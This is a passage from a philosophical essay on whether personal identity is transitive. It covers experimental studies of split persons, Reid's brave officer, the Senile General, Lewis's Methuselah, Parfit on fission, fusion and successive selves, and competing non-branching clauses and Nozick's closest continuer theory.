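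The result changed little when Weaver and Turri varied whether surgeons transplanted the halves of Derek's brain into two bodies, whether the figures fetched clothes instead of hugging relatives, whether they stayed for a second or a week, and whether one gained weight while the other lost it. In each experiment, between 70 and 80 per cent of those who read about two figures chose the description in which Derek did both things. When Weaver and Turri asked where Derek was, the share who put him in both places varied more, from 51 to 88 per cent.

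Weaver and Turri conclude that ordinary judgments do not follow the rule that one person can be in only one place at a time. Judgments can break that rule without violating transitivity. Someone who thinks Derek is on both Venus and Mars may also think that the man on Venus *is* the man on Mars, which is what transitivity requires. Many participants apparently did think this. In the experiment that varied the length of the stay, one figure fetched Derek's shirt from Venus and the other fetched his trousers from Mars, and 82 per cent agreed at least somewhat that the same person had fetched both. The story may have encouraged this answer, since it ended with a single man on Earth holding the shirt and the trousers.

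The strongest sign of real intransitivity comes from Woike, Collard and Hood's *Putting your money where your self is* (2020). They asked 1,525 people to imagine that an accident in hyperspace would split them into two people, A and B. The participant's body, personality, memory, friends and possessions each went to either A or B, and the other got a random stranger's, so A and B were plainly different from each other. In the first study, participants divided $100,000 of compensation between the two, and the most common choice was an equal split. This could show that they identified with both, but some of them said they split the money equally to be fair.

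The second study removed that option by making participants leave an indivisible inheritance to either A or B. Memory mattered most, and the odds of choosing B were about nine and a half times higher when B had the participant's memories. On average, participants rejected the statement that they would be two people after the accident, but some endorsed it. Those who identified more with both A and B tended to agree with it more, with a correlation of 0.35. Identifying with both A and B while agreeing that they would be two people comes close to violating transitivity, though only a minority held this combination of views with any confidence.

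De Freitas and Rips (2024), in *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, doubt that such answers reveal a non-transitive concept. In their first experiment, they gave 350 participants a story in which scientists make a perfect copy of the participant. When the original was still alive and the story described the copy from the outside, 87 per cent said that the original was them, and 13 per cent chose both. More people chose the copy if the original had died, or if the story described waking up as the copy. De Freitas and Rips take this to mean that the original and the copy compete to count as the participant, and that only one of them can.

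In another experiment the scientists killed the original and later revived it. Of those who had at first identified with the copy, 23 per cent switched to the original when it came back, as this theory predicts. But 41 per cent switched to both.

De Freitas and Rips then returned to Derek, whose original body disappears, so that neither successor has a better claim. They asked one group of participants which of the two was Derek, and 62 per cent answered "both". A separate group had to decide who could get into bed with Derek's wife, and 57 per cent said both. The difference was statistically significant but small, and a majority accepted both successors even when the question was practical.

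In the last experiment, 103 people tried to imagine being in two houses at once, and only 26 per cent reported feeling like two consciousnesses. The others reported a single one, such as one that switched between the houses or watched them side by side. This is better evidence about imagination than about identity, because someone may be unable to imagine two points of view at once and still believe that she would have both.

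There is also some doubt about what participants mean by their answers. *One but not the same* (2022) explains that "same person" has several uses in ordinary English, and an experiment can elicit one that has nothing to do with numerical identity, as with the old schoolfellows' remark about the general. The paper also argues that using one pronoun for a man under several descriptions already treats him as numerically identical across them. If so, anyone who tells Reid's story in the usual way has taken the general to be the boy, regardless of how they would answer a questionnaire.

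None of these three studies asked about forgetting. A direct test of Reid's case would explain what the boy, the officer and the general can each remember, then ask separate groups whether the officer is the boy, whether the general is the officer and whether the general is the boy. If most people answered yes, yes and no, a defender of direct memory would have good evidence that "same person" is not transitive in ordinary use. The proof from Leibniz's Law that identity is transitive would still hold, so ordinary speakers would not be using "same person" to mean identity.

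## Lost middles and gradual change

In Reid's story, the chain of memories from the general to the boy runs through the officer. But old people often keep their memories of childhood after losing those of middle life, and then the stages of a life must be linked another way. Paul Grice described such a case in 1941, and John Perry named it the Senile General. As in Reid's version, the officer remembers the flogging. The general remembers it too, but has permanently forgotten everything that happened to him as an officer.

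### Ordered and unordered chains

Gustafsson (2018), in *Non-branching personal persistence*, uses the Senile General to distinguish two versions of the chain theory. An *ordered chain* runs in one direction in time, while an *unordered chain* may go back to an earlier stage and then forward again.

| Case | Pair of stages | Direct memory link | Ordered chain | Unordered chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
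| Brave officer | boy and officer | yes | yes | yes |
| | officer and general | yes | yes | yes |
| | boy and general | no | yes | yes |
| Senile General | boy and officer | yes | yes | yes |
| | boy and general | yes | yes | yes |
| | officer and general | no | no | yes |

In the Senile General, the only chain connecting the officer to the general goes back to the boy and then forward again. So if "same person" requires an ordered chain, the officer is the boy and the boy is the general, but the officer is not the general. Transitivity fails again, this time with the boy as the middle term.

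The ancestral of any relation is transitive, but making it symmetric afterwards can make it non-transitive. For example, "ancestor or descendant" is symmetric but not transitive. You are your grandmother's descendant, and she is your cousin's ancestor, but you are neither ancestor nor descendant of your cousin. An ordered chain that may start from either end behaves the same way. For an unordered chain, we make each link symmetric first and then build the chain. You and your cousin are then connected, because the chain can go up the family tree and down again.

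Grice's story works only if the general forgets in a particular way. If he lost his middle years slowly, and each day still remembered something of the day before, an ordered chain of daily memories would lead from the officer to the general, even though the general recalls nothing of the campaign. A stroke would break the chain if he woke from it with no memories later than his schooldays. Dementia would also break it if he remembered school but not yesterday, and then no ordered chain would join even one day to the next. Parfit's other links, such as lasting beliefs and habits, would fill many of these gaps, but a severe enough illness could destroy those too.

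### Back to the boy and forward again

The philosopher Anthony Brueckner maintains that the officer and the general are the same person, and he argues that only unordered chains give this result. If the officer is the boy, then the boy is the officer, so whatever relation we use as the criterion of identity must also hold in both directions. We can then follow the links from the officer to the boy and on to the general. This conclusion also matches what most people would say about an old soldier who talks only of his schooldays.

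Gustafsson objects that unordered chains fail to distinguish the branches of a divided life. He adapts a case of Parfit's in which surgeons transplant the two halves of a man's brain into two bodies, and the men who wake up are Lefty and Righty. Righty dies first, and Lefty lives on as Old Lefty. Old Lefty should count as the same person as Lefty, but not as Righty. But an unordered chain leads from Old Lefty back to the man before the operation, and from him forward to Righty. Such chains join every stage in the story to every other, so they relate Old Lefty to Righty exactly as they relate him to Lefty. A non-branching clause, which withholds identity where continuity divides, does not help, because a relation that joins all the stages to one another does not divide.

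Brueckner could try to limit unordered chains to cases in which no two stages exist at the same time, but Gustafsson describes a case that makes this difficult. A machine on Earth scans a man, destroys his body and beams the information to the Moon and to Mars. A replica steps out on the Moon and dies before the signal reaches Mars, where a second replica steps out. Each remembers the man on Earth and neither remembers the other, so the memory links form the same pattern as in the Senile General. Yet few people would say that the replica on Mars is the one who died on the Moon. The obvious difference is that the officer and the general have the same brain and body, but a theory based only on memory links has to treat the two cases alike.

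Gustafsson's own theory keeps ordered chains and restores transitivity by counting the boy, the officer and the general in Grice's story as three different persons. This is hard to accept in the officer's case. He remembers the flogging, and the theory makes him a different person from the boy only because the general, decades later, has forgotten the campaign.

Gustafsson recognises this worry and mentions that it can be avoided by allowing links only between stages with no gap in time between them. The officer would then be the boy, but the general's memory of the flogging would no longer connect him with the boy, so direct memory would not be sufficient for identity. Gustafsson prefers to replace memory as the criterion with a shared stream of consciousness, since nothing in the usual story about memory loss shows that such a stream stopped between the officer and the general.

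### Methuselah's many persons

Methuselah, in the Bible, lives for 969 years. In "Survival and Identity" (1976), the American philosopher David Lewis supposed that Methuselah's psychological links fade out over 137 years. There is never a sudden break, and every day he remembers the day before. But when he dies, he remembers nothing that happened before he was 832.

On the plain chain view, the dying man is the same person as the Methuselah of 20, although they have no memories, plans or opinions in common. Lewis thought this was wrong. *The Memory Criterion and the Problem of Backward Causation* quotes him as calling it "an extravagance" for short-lived creatures like us to speak of becoming a different person in later life. Lewis wanted to make this "literally true" for Methuselah after a century and a half or so. *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001) contrasts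 his view with the standard psychological theory, on which a future person can be you without any direct link to you now.

Lewis regarded a person as a collection of stages. According to the lecture handout *Lewis* (2001), each stage must have the right psychological relation to all the others, and the collection must not be part of a larger one that also meets this condition. Without the second requirement, your stages on Tuesdays alone would count as a person.

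To apply the rule, we can divide Methuselah's life into 969 stages of one year each, and count two stages as linked if they fall within the same stretch of 137 years. Years 1 to 137 make up one person, years 2 to 138 make up another, and so on up to years 833 to 969, which gives 833 persons. The stage for year 400 belongs to 137 of them, those that begin in years 264 to 400. Shorter stages would yield more persons. Philosophers call it *multiple occupancy* when one person-stage belongs to two or more persons at once.

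Each of these persons is identical only with itself, so identity remains transitive, but the relation of being stages of a common person does not. The stages at years 1 and 100 stand in that relation, and so do those at years 100 and 200, but those at years 1 and 200 do not. If we use direct memory as the link, the same theory implies that there are two persons in Reid's story, one consisting of the boy and the officer and the other of the officer and the general.

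Allowing persons to overlap removes one difficulty for the direct-memory view. *The Memory Criterion and the Problem of Backward Causation* describes someone in 2004 whose earliest memory is of an event in 1937. A blow to the head destroys that memory, and the earliest one left is from 1938. If a person's existence goes back only as far as he can remember, the blow has changed when he began to exist. Lewis can say that the person who began in 1938 already existed before the blow, and that the blow ended only the person who began in 1937. The paper objects that this theory multiplies persons enormously, and that the problem about origins returns unless we also deny that any of them could have lived differently, for example by avoiding the blow.

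Lewis also wanted to show that what matters in survival is both identity and psychological connection. Parfit, in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, argued that on Lewis's own account one can occur without the other. Parfit used the case of a man who divides, but the objection also applies to Methuselah. In year 400, the person who consists of years 300 to 436 has strong links to the man of year 450. If links are what matters, he has what matters in that man's survival, even though he will have ceased to exist by then.

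According to the handout, Lewis replies that two persons who share a stage have exactly the same thoughts at that time, so one cannot have what matters in survival while the other lacks it. This seems right, but it helps Parfit more than Lewis, because the person who ends in year 436 has what matters just as much as the persons who continue to year 450, even though he doesn't survive.

### How much change a person can survive

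In his figure of 137 years, Lewis treats a link as either present or absent. Suppose instead that links weaken gradually, so that the share of psychological features common to two stages of Methuselah's life falls steadily from all to none as the gap between them grows to 137 years. Two stages *g* years apart then share 1 − *g*/137 of their features.

| Years between the stages | Share of features in common |
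|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 30 | 78% |
| 60 | 56% |
| 90 | 34% |
| 120 | 12% |
| 137 or more | none |

Personal identity would not be transitive if two stages belonged to the same person exactly when they shared at least half of their features. By this rule, the Methuselah of 200 is the Methuselah of 260, who is the Methuselah of 320. But the Methuselahs of 200 and 320 share only 12 per cent of their features, so by the same rule they are different persons. Berkeley's case of A, B and C and Reid's brave officer case have the same structure.

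Changing the threshold does not help Lewis, just as it did not help Alciphron. If the required share is *t*, two steps that each barely meet it can leave a share of only 2*t* − 1, or nothing if *t* is less than a half. This is less than *t* unless *t* is 1.

A chain theorist like Parfit applies the threshold only to stages a day apart. This restores transitivity but limits only how fast a person can change, not how much. Methuselah keeps more than 99.99 per cent of his features from one day to the next. If he lived for ten thousand years, he would replace all his memories and opinions about seventy times and still count as the same person.

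This result is hard to avoid, because anyone who rejects it but keeps identity transitive has to find two neighbouring days that belong to different persons.

If we stipulated that a person ends on his 137th birthday and a new one begins, the new person would wake up remembering almost everything the old one had remembered the night before. Parfit discusses a similar borderline in *Reasons and Persons*. He imagines a range of possible operations in which surgeons replace more and more of his cells with cells like Greta Garbo's. In the first case they replace nothing, and in the last the patient is a replica of Garbo. Neighbouring cases differ only by a few cells and a small psychological change.

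Parfit finds it incredible that such a difference could separate life from death. He says we could choose a line, but it would be irrational to think that the case on one side is as good as survival and the next is as bad as death. He concludes that in the middle of the range, the question of whether the patient would still be him is *empty*. We could know everything that had happened and still be unable to answer it.

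Another proposal is that continuity comes in degrees, so that a long life might be less unified than a short one. David Brink suggests that two stages are more continuous if the links in the chain between them are stronger. Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, develops this idea using a series of increasingly demanding thresholds, which makes a chain as strong as its weakest link. He compares St Paul, who changed suddenly on the road to Damascus, with someone who changes direction repeatedly but never as sharply. The second life counts as more continuous than Paul's, although it is much less unified overall.

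Steuwer concludes that continuity is better understood as something that either holds or does not. The case of Methuselah is another reason to think so. All his daily links are equally strong, so by this measure he is as continuous with the youth of 20 as with himself yesterday. The measure therefore misses the gradual fading that Lewis wanted to capture.

### Successive selves

Parfit accepts that Methuselah is one person throughout. In a note to his reply to Lewis, he separates two claims that Lewis had treated as one: "He will be a different person", which means that the same person will have changed, and "It will not be him any longer", which means that there will be someone else. Parfit thinks the second claim requires a break in continuity, and Methuselah's life contains none.

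But Parfit did not think this settles how Methuselah should feel about his remote future. In his 1971 article *Personal Identity*, he imagines beings who are like us except that they reproduce by dividing. One of them is as close psychologically to its immediate successors as Parfit is to himself tomorrow. It has fewer and fewer links with later successors, until it is as distant from a remote one as Parfit is from his great-great-grandson. A chain still joins the two, and Parfit suggests the terms "ancestral self" and "descendant self" for stages joined in this way. But he thinks these beings would need other words for direct links, since connectedness matters more to them than continuity.

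Parfit believed that connectedness matters more in human lives too. Steuwer sets out the reasons Parfit later gave. Losing all your memories of your life so far would matter to you, even if a chain still connected you with your past. Most people also want their lives to have some overall unity, and they hope to keep certain parts of their characters.

Parfit therefore proposed that we sometimes speak of a person's *successive selves*. A self lasts as long as the direct links remain strong, while a chain of links joins these selves into one person. The general could say that an earlier self robbed the orchard. In *On "The Importance of Self-Identity"* (1971), Parfit suggests that someone may be justified in not identifying with himself at another time if the links between the two are weak, and that talk of successive selves can express this attitude.

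Parfit compares selves of this kind to "Medieval England", which is a way of referring to part of a country's history. They are not further things to be counted in addition to people. Speakers can decide where one self ends and another begins, and may decide differently on different occasions. Parfit says such remarks can be more or less defensible, but not literally false. This looseness is harmless because he still uses "same person" for identity. If the general calls the officer "myself" and the boy "a former self", the general is not denying that he is the boy.

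In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit says that most people care less about their distant future simply because it is distant. But someone could also care less because fewer of her present hopes and loves will survive until then. If we told her that the distant future is just as much *her* future, she could agree but reply that connectedness is what matters. Parfit thinks her attitude could not be irrational, although he adds in a note that it may be morally questionable because it would leave her later selves without a voice.

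Steuwer doubts that concern fades in this way. Suppose you learn that you will develop Alzheimer's disease, and that someone will then torture you. Few links will connect you with the victim, yet you would surely be as horrified as if you were going to be healthy. Steuwer thinks Parfit confuses wanting to keep our memories with caring about our future selves only to the extent that they keep them. He compares us to parents who badly want their children to succeed but do not love them less if they fail.

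The example is convincing for pain, but some of our concerns for the future seem to depend on direct links. Methuselah at 100 might reasonably dread torture at 400, yet see no point in saving money to pursue an ambition he will have lost by then. If so, connectedness matters for some purposes and identity for others.

Another objection is that Parfit's reply concedes Reid's point. Reid said that identity has no degrees, and that the general is the boy no matter what he has forgotten. Parfit agrees with both claims, at least about ordinary lives. Because of the Garbo cases, he denies that questions of identity always have an answer, but he does not think that fading memories alone leave the general's identity in doubt. He uses direct links to explain what we should care about, and the chain of links to explain identity.

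Marya Schechtman makes a similar complaint on Locke's behalf, in a passage that *The Memory Criterion and the Problem of Backward Causation* quotes. She objects that the chain theorists give up the direct awareness that made Locke's theory attractive, and then say that direct connections matter more than the chain.

Parfit concedes that identity cannot consist in direct memory, which is the most the officer's story could prove, but not that identity is simple. According to the abstract of his 1971 article, identity is all-or-nothing only in its logic, and in its nature is "a matter of degree". Reid would have accepted that its logic is all-or-nothing but denied that its nature is a matter of degree. He held that the general's being the boy is a basic fact, which memory can only help us to discover. Parfit thinks it consists in the links that lead back through the officer, and that once we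 know about those, there is nothing further to find out.

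## Minds that divide or merge

The memory chain that makes the general the same person as the boy runs through a single officer, but the definition of a chain also allows branching. If a chain led forward from one person to two, the theory that removed Reid's contradiction from Locke's account would produce a similar contradiction.

### One brain, two bodies

People have survived strokes and injuries that disabled one hemisphere of the brain, because the other hemisphere took over its functions. Noonan argues from this that half a brain is enough for survival. Most philosophers agree that Brown would survive if surgeons put his brain into Robinson's body. If a stroke had first destroyed half of Brown's brain and the surgeons moved only the remaining half, he would presumably still survive.

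In 1967 the British philosopher David Wiggins asked what would happen if surgeons transplanted both halves of a man's brain, each into a different body. Parfit took up the case in 1971, and philosophers now call it *fission*. The two men who wake up, Lefty and Righty, both have the original man's character and seem to remember his life.

The memory links form a fork. One joins Lefty to the original man and another joins Righty to him, but none joins Lefty to Righty, because neither can remember what the other has done since the operation. Suppose that two person-stages belong to the same person if and only if an ordered chain joins them, that is, a chain that runs in one direction in time. Then:

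1. An ordered chain joins Lefty to the original man, so Lefty is the original man.
2. An ordered chain joins the original man to Righty, so the original man is Righty.
3. By transitivity, Lefty is Righty.
4. No ordered chain joins Lefty to Righty, so Lefty is not Righty.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other. The original man plays the same role as the officer in Reid's argument, since he is the same person as each of two stages that are not the same person as each other. As in the Senile General, the problem is that ordered chains are transitive only if we keep going in one direction. An unordered chain would make Lefty and Righty one person, even though Righty may be asleep in one hospital while Lefty eats breakfast in another.

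Parfit considers the possibility that the original man does not survive the operation. But the man would have survived if the surgeons had destroyed one half of his brain, so Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?"

If he survives as only one of the two, something has to make him Lefty and not Righty, although they are exactly alike at first. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm, whom Parfit quotes, insisted that the question "Will I be Lefty?" has a definite answer even if all our usual criteria break down. Reid could have agreed, since he thought a self has no parts and so cannot divide. But Lefty and Righty have equally vivid memories of the original man's life, so at least one of them is wrong about who he was. That is awkward for Reid, who thought distinct memory assures us of our identity.

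The original man might also survive as both, as one person with two bodies and a divided mind. This is less absurd than it sounds. Surgeons have treated epilepsy by cutting the fibres that connect the hemispheres, and Noonan describes experiments on the patients. If the word "hat" appears only in the left half of a patient's visual field, his left hand will pick out a hat from among hidden objects, while he insists he saw nothing. Parfit imagines being able to disconnect his own hemispheres at will. In a mathematics exam he divides his mind, tries a different method with each half, then reunites it and writes out the better answer. He would remember doing both calculations, and it would be natural to say that one person did both.

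Parfit does not think this description suits Lefty and Righty. Their minds will never reunite, and after some years living far apart they might not recognise each other. We could say instead that the two men together make up the original man, as three crowns make up the Pope's crown. But if they fought a duel and Lefty shot Righty, we would have to decide whether this was murder, suicide or both, and how many people were left.

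### Two people becoming one

In *fusion*, two people's bodies grow together while they are unconscious, and one person wakes up. Parfit supposes that this person can keep the memories of both. If one of the two likes Palladio and plans to visit Venice, and the other likes Giotto and plans to visit Padua, the new person can have both tastes and make both trips. If their traits conflict, as when one hates red hair and votes Labour while the other loves red hair and votes Conservative, the new person may be a floating voter who is indifferent to red hair.

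In fusion, separate people merge into one. An ordered chain joins each of the original people to the person who wakes up, so each of them is that person. By transitivity, they are also the same person as each other, although no ordered chain joins them and they may have been strangers. The middle term in this argument is the latest stage, whereas in fission it is the earliest.

Parfit thinks fusion is less clearly a way of surviving than fission. Lefty and Righty are just like the original man, but the fused person is only partly like either of his predecessors. Still, many people welcome treatments that change some of their characteristics and desires, and Parfit says only the very self-satisfied would think of such changes as death. People about to fuse could also choose compatible partners, as people do when they marry.

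### Two persons from the start

David Lewis accepted that the original man's stages are related in the right way to both Lefty's and Righty's, and concluded that there were two persons all along. Both include the stages before the operation, but one continues with Lefty's stages and the other with Righty's. Gilmore, in *Homunculi are people too!*, compares the two persons to roads that share a stretch before they fork. Similarly, after a fusion, two persons who began separately share all their later stages.

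These results follow from the definition that Lewis also applied to Methuselah, on which a person is a largest possible collection of interrelated stages. The early stages and Lefty's stages form one such collection, which can't include Righty's stages because they are not related to Lefty's. Gilmore thinks it an advantage that Lewis needs no special rule for fission. But he thinks the definition needs a small repair, because it implies that no person could be part of a larger person, such as a creature whose cells are clusters of galaxies.

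On Lewis's theory, the argument that Lefty is Righty fails because "the original man" could refer to either Lefty or Righty, two different persons who shared the early stages. As with Methuselah, identity is transitive, but the relation of being stages of the same person is not. An early stage belongs to the same person as Lefty's later stages and to the same person as Righty's later stages, but those later stages belong to different persons.

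An obvious objection is that only one man checked into the hospital. The course notes *Survival and Identity* explain how Lewis can agree. Two persons are *identical at a time* if they both exist and have the same stage at that time. A receptionist who counts patients by this relation will register one man before the operation and two afterwards. Similarly, a pedestrian who crosses a stretch shared by two roads crosses only one road.

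John Perry had already developed a related view in "Can the Self Divide?" (1972). Morel, in *The division of individuals*, lists three ways of talking that Perry worked out: the branch language, the person-stage language and the lifetime language. Each has its own concept of what a person consists of. In the branch language, a person is a single route through the fork, as on Lewis's theory. In the lifetime language, which Perry preferred, the person we refer to at a given time includes every stage continuous with the stage at that time. Before the operation, that person includes the whole fork, so we can truly say that the patient will be in both beds. After the operation, "Lefty" and "Righty" refer to two different persons, whose histories both include the early stages.

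The number of surplus persons grows quickly if division is common. Parfit imagines beings who fuse with a partner every autumn and divide every spring. If chains relate the stages of a life, Lewis has to count a separate person for each route through these divisions, so a stage with ten springs ahead of it belongs to at least 2¹⁰, or 1,024, persons.

Sider points out in *All the World's a Stage* that Lewis is committed to persons who share stages. Sider's own stage theory can avoid the surplus of persons, because it treats the patient as a single momentary stage that has both Lefty and Righty as later counterparts. The patient will therefore be Lefty and will also be Righty, though he is not identical with either.

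### The wrong person

Lewis held that identity and psychological links can both be what matters in survival, because two stages have the right psychological relation exactly when they are stages of one person.

In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit replied that this is not the coincidence Lewis needs. Suppose that Righty dies soon after the operation and Lefty lives for many years. Before the operation, the person who will end as Righty has a present stage strongly linked to Lefty's later life. If those links are what matters, this person has what matters in his survival. But he will die soon after the operation, and the long life belongs to the person who ends as Lefty. Lewis can say that the present stage and the later ones are stages of one person, but Parfit asks whether this isn't "the wrong person".

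Lewis showed that psychologically linked stages always belong to *some* person in common. He needed to show that any stage linked to a given person's present stage is a stage of *that* person, and his own account of fission implies that this is false. Counting Lefty and Righty as one person with two bodies would not make identity match psychological links either, because their stages would then belong to one person without being linked.

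Parfit also finds it strange to count an ordinary-looking patient as two people only because of what will happen to him later. He compares this to claiming that East and West Germany were different nations even before 1945.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, answers that the person who ends as Righty could not have wanted his own survival in particular. Before the operation the two persons share every thought, and one thought cannot be a separate selfish wish for each of them, so they can only wish in the plural. Lewis distinguishes a weak desire that at least one of them survive from a strong desire that all of them survive. When Righty dies early, only the weak desire is satisfied. Lewis argues that the strong desire cannot be what matters, because it also goes unsatisfied for the person who lives on as Lefty, and he plainly has what matters.

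Lewis supports this with an example from a novel by Justin Leiber, in which people can buy a kind of insurance. Technicians record your mind from time to time, and if you die in an accident, they play the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. On Lewis's theory, the person who dies in the accident is not the one who wakes up, although the two shared all their stages until the last recording. Someone who would be fairly content with this insurance mainly has the weak desire.

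A patient who does not know that he will divide simply thinks "let me survive". Lewis says this desire cannot be satisfied, because it rests on the false assumption that there is only one of him. He concludes that the patient, like the rest of us, must also have the weak plural desire, though we seldom think of it.

This is a lot to attribute to people who have never heard of fission. Lewis admits that the plural desires are "not perfectly commonsensical". If I am satisfied that somebody who shares my present thoughts will live on, even if I won't, I am very close to accepting Parfit's view that identity is not what matters.

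### Continuity without rivals

Another response is to count one person before the operation and deny that he is either Lefty or Righty. Shoemaker suggested this in 1970, and Parfit adopted it in 1971. Both relied on a *non-branching clause*, under which continuity amounts to identity only where it does not divide.

The clause answers an argument by Bernard Williams, which Parfit discusses. If a man today were psychologically continuous with Guy Fawkes, we might say that he was Guy Fawkes. But two men could be continuous with Fawkes, and they could not both be him. Williams held that we should not assert an important judgement in one case and deny it in another unless our grounds differ in an important way. The first man's relation to Fawkes is the same whether or not there is a second man, so Williams concluded that he is not Fawkes in either case, and that identity requires the same body.

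Parfit draws the opposite conclusion from the same principle. He thinks psychological continuity makes the judgement important, so the man without a rival is Fawkes. If there are two men, neither is Fawkes, but each has a relation to him that is just as good as identity.

Critics object that the clause violates the *only x and y principle*, which says that whether x and y are the same person cannot depend on facts about anyone else. Under the clause, the original man wakes up as Lefty if the surgeon drops the right half of the brain, but not if that half is successfully transplanted, even though Lefty is the same in both cases. A patient who wanted above all to go on existing would therefore have a reason to bribe the surgeon to drop the right half. Gustafsson sets this objection aside and asks whether anyone has stated the clause correctly.

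### Writing the clause

Two stages *connect* if an ordered chain joins them, whichever comes first, and every stage counts as connecting with itself. In symbols, *xRy* means that *x* connects with *y*, and *xIy* means that *x* and *y* are stages of the same person.

Parfit's clause of 1971 makes *x* and *y* the same person if they connect and nobody who exists at the same time as one of them connects with the other. This rules out that Lefty is the original man, because Righty exists at the same time as Lefty and connects with the original man. But Gustafsson shows that the clause goes wrong if Righty dies first and Lefty grows old:

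- Old Lefty is Lefty. They connect, and although Righty exists at the same time as Lefty, Righty does not connect with Old Lefty.
- Old Lefty is the original man. They connect, and neither of them has a rival at the same time.
- Lefty is not the original man, because of Righty.

So "same person" is not transitive, which is what Parfit introduced the clause to prevent. It also seems to follow that the original man, who did not survive as Lefty, comes back when Righty dies.

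In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit required instead that no *different person* be continuous with the earlier one. Gustafsson objects that we cannot apply this requirement until we know who counts as a different person. In the brave officer case, the requirement is consistent with the boy, the officer and the general all being one person, but also with their being three different people. He also notes that it excludes fission but not fusion. The person who wakes up after a fusion has no rival, so the requirement would make him the same person as each of two different people. Shoemaker's version of the clause has the odd implication that a man who is about to divide is not the same person as himself.

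Parfit's last clause, from 1993, is better. It makes two stages the same person if they connect with each other and with exactly the same stages. In symbols, *xIy* if and only if *xRy* and, for every stage *z*, *xRz* if and only if *yRz*. This relation must be transitive, because if *x* connects with exactly the same stages as *y*, and *y* with exactly the same stages as *w*, then *x* connects with exactly the same stages as *w*. The clause also gives the right result when Lefty outlives Righty. Righty connects with the original man but not with Lefty, so Lefty is not the same person as the original man, though he is the same person as Old Lefty.

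Gustafsson's objection concerns a man whom surgeons divide into Lefty and Righty and later reunite in one body. The original man and the reunited man each connect with Lefty, Righty and each other. Since every stage also connects with itself, these two connect with exactly the same stages, and so they are one person. But Lefty and Righty do not connect with each other, so neither of them is that person. The original man therefore ceases to exist when he divides and returns when the two halves reunite. Gustafsson thinks it odd to count him as the same person, because the continuity branched in between.

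### Gustafsson's clause

Gustafsson therefore looks for branching throughout the period from one stage to the other. On his proposal, two stages belong to the same person if they connect and the continuity between them never runs through different branches. Two stages are on different branches if some stage connects with one of them but not with the other. In symbols, *xIy* if and only if *xRy* and there are no stages *u* and *v* such that:

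- neither *u* nor *v* comes before both *x* and *y*, or after both of them;
- *uRx* and *vRy*; and
- for some stage *z*, either *uRz* and not *vRz*, or *vRz* and not *uRz*.

If *x* is the original man and *y* is the reunited man, Lefty can be *u* and Righty can be *v*. Both come between *x* and *y*, Lefty connects with the original man, and Righty connects with the reunited man. Lefty can also be *z*, since he connects with himself but not with Righty. So the original man and the reunited man are different persons. By contrast, if the operation takes place when the original man is forty, he is the same person at twenty and at thirty, because the branching comes after both stages.

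Gustafsson proves that the relation is transitive. The proof is simplest if we treat stages as momentary. Suppose that *x* and *y* are the same person. If we let *u* be *x* and *v* be *y*, it follows that *x* and *y* must connect with exactly the same stages. If *u* is instead any stage between them that connects with *x*, and *v* is still *y*, then that stage must also connect with exactly the same stages as *y*.

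Suppose that *a* is the same person as *b*, and *b* is the same person as *c*. Then *a*, *b* and *c* all connect with the same stages. Since *c* connects with itself, *a* connects with *c*. Whatever order the three come in, any stage between *a* and *c* lies either between *a* and *b* or between *b* and *c*. If that stage connects with *a* or *c*, it connects with exactly the same stages as *b* does. So there are no different branches between *a* and *c*, and they are the same person.

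The table compares Gustafsson's clause with Parfit's first and last attempts.

| Case | Parfit's 1971 clause | Parfit's last clause | Gustafsson's clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave officer | one person | one person | one person |
| Senile General | the boy is the officer and the general, but they are not each other | three persons | three persons |
| Fission, with Lefty outliving Righty | Old Lefty is Lefty and the original man, but they are not each other | only Lefty and Old Lefty are the same | only Lefty and Old Lefty are the same |
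| Fission, with the halves reunited | only the original and the reunited man are the same | only the original and the reunited man are the same | no two are the same |

Not everyone will agree with Gustafsson about the last case. His clause implies that if surgeons put the two halves of the man's brain in separate bodies for only ten minutes, the original man never comes back. Someone who thinks Parfit's student is the same person before and after his exam may also think this man is the same person before and after the ten minutes. But Parfit's last clause is hardly more attractive, since it implies that the man is absent for those ten minutes while two other people have the halves of his brain.

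### When the future decides the past

Under Gustafsson's clause, whether two stages belong to the same person can depend on what happens after both of them, as it does for the boy and the officer in the Senile General. The philosopher H. Yi raised a similar worry about scanning. Suppose that a clinic scans a man at twenty and stores the record, and that a technician uses it forty years later to build a replica. The replica remembers the man's life up to the scan but nothing after it, so it connects with the man at twenty but not with the man at forty. By Gustafsson's clause, the man at twenty and the man at forty are then different persons, though they would have been the same person if the technician had not built the replica.

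Yi complained that a mere scan would then end a person's existence. Gustafsson replies that the scan does so only in combination with the later making of the replica. This is correct, but when the man is forty, neither he nor a court can know whether he is the person who took out a loan at twenty, because that depends on what a technician will do twenty years later.

Later events settle some facts about the past. An election, for example, can settle whether a woman gave birth to a future mayor, but it does not change how many children she had. The replica, however, changes how many persons lived this man's life.

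The restriction that Gustafsson mentions for the Senile General, which excludes links across a gap in time, would help here too. The replica's memories would not connect him with the youth, and the man of forty would be the person who took out the loan. But the restriction would also mean that nobody could survive as a replica built after a delay, even if there were no rival.

### The closest continuer

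Robert Nozick proposed in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) that a later thing is the same as an earlier one if it continues the earlier one closely enough, and more closely than anything else does. He applied this to the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace its planks one at a time while someone stores the old planks and later reassembles them. The repaired ship has an unbroken history, and the reassembled ship has the original planks. If these count equally, the two ships tie, and neither is the original.

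A tie between Lefty and Righty also means that the original man is neither of them. But suppose that Lefty keeps 90 per cent of the original man's psychological features and Righty keeps 60 per cent. If half is enough for continuity, a non-branching clause still implies that he is neither. Nozick can say that the original man is Lefty, which seems more natural. If the figures were 61 and 60 per cent, however, a single percentage point would decide whether the original man survived.

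Slors (2004), in *The Closest Continuer View Revisited*, observes that Nozick's theory allows human beings to divide but not persons. Slors argues that the theory is still a real account of what persons are, though this restriction might suggest that "person" is only a practical label. On Slors's reading, the theory is *externalist*, and Nozick offers it as the solution to a problem that internalist theories cannot solve. The case of Lefty and Righty gives this some support, since any internal relation that joins the original man to one of them could equally join him to the other.

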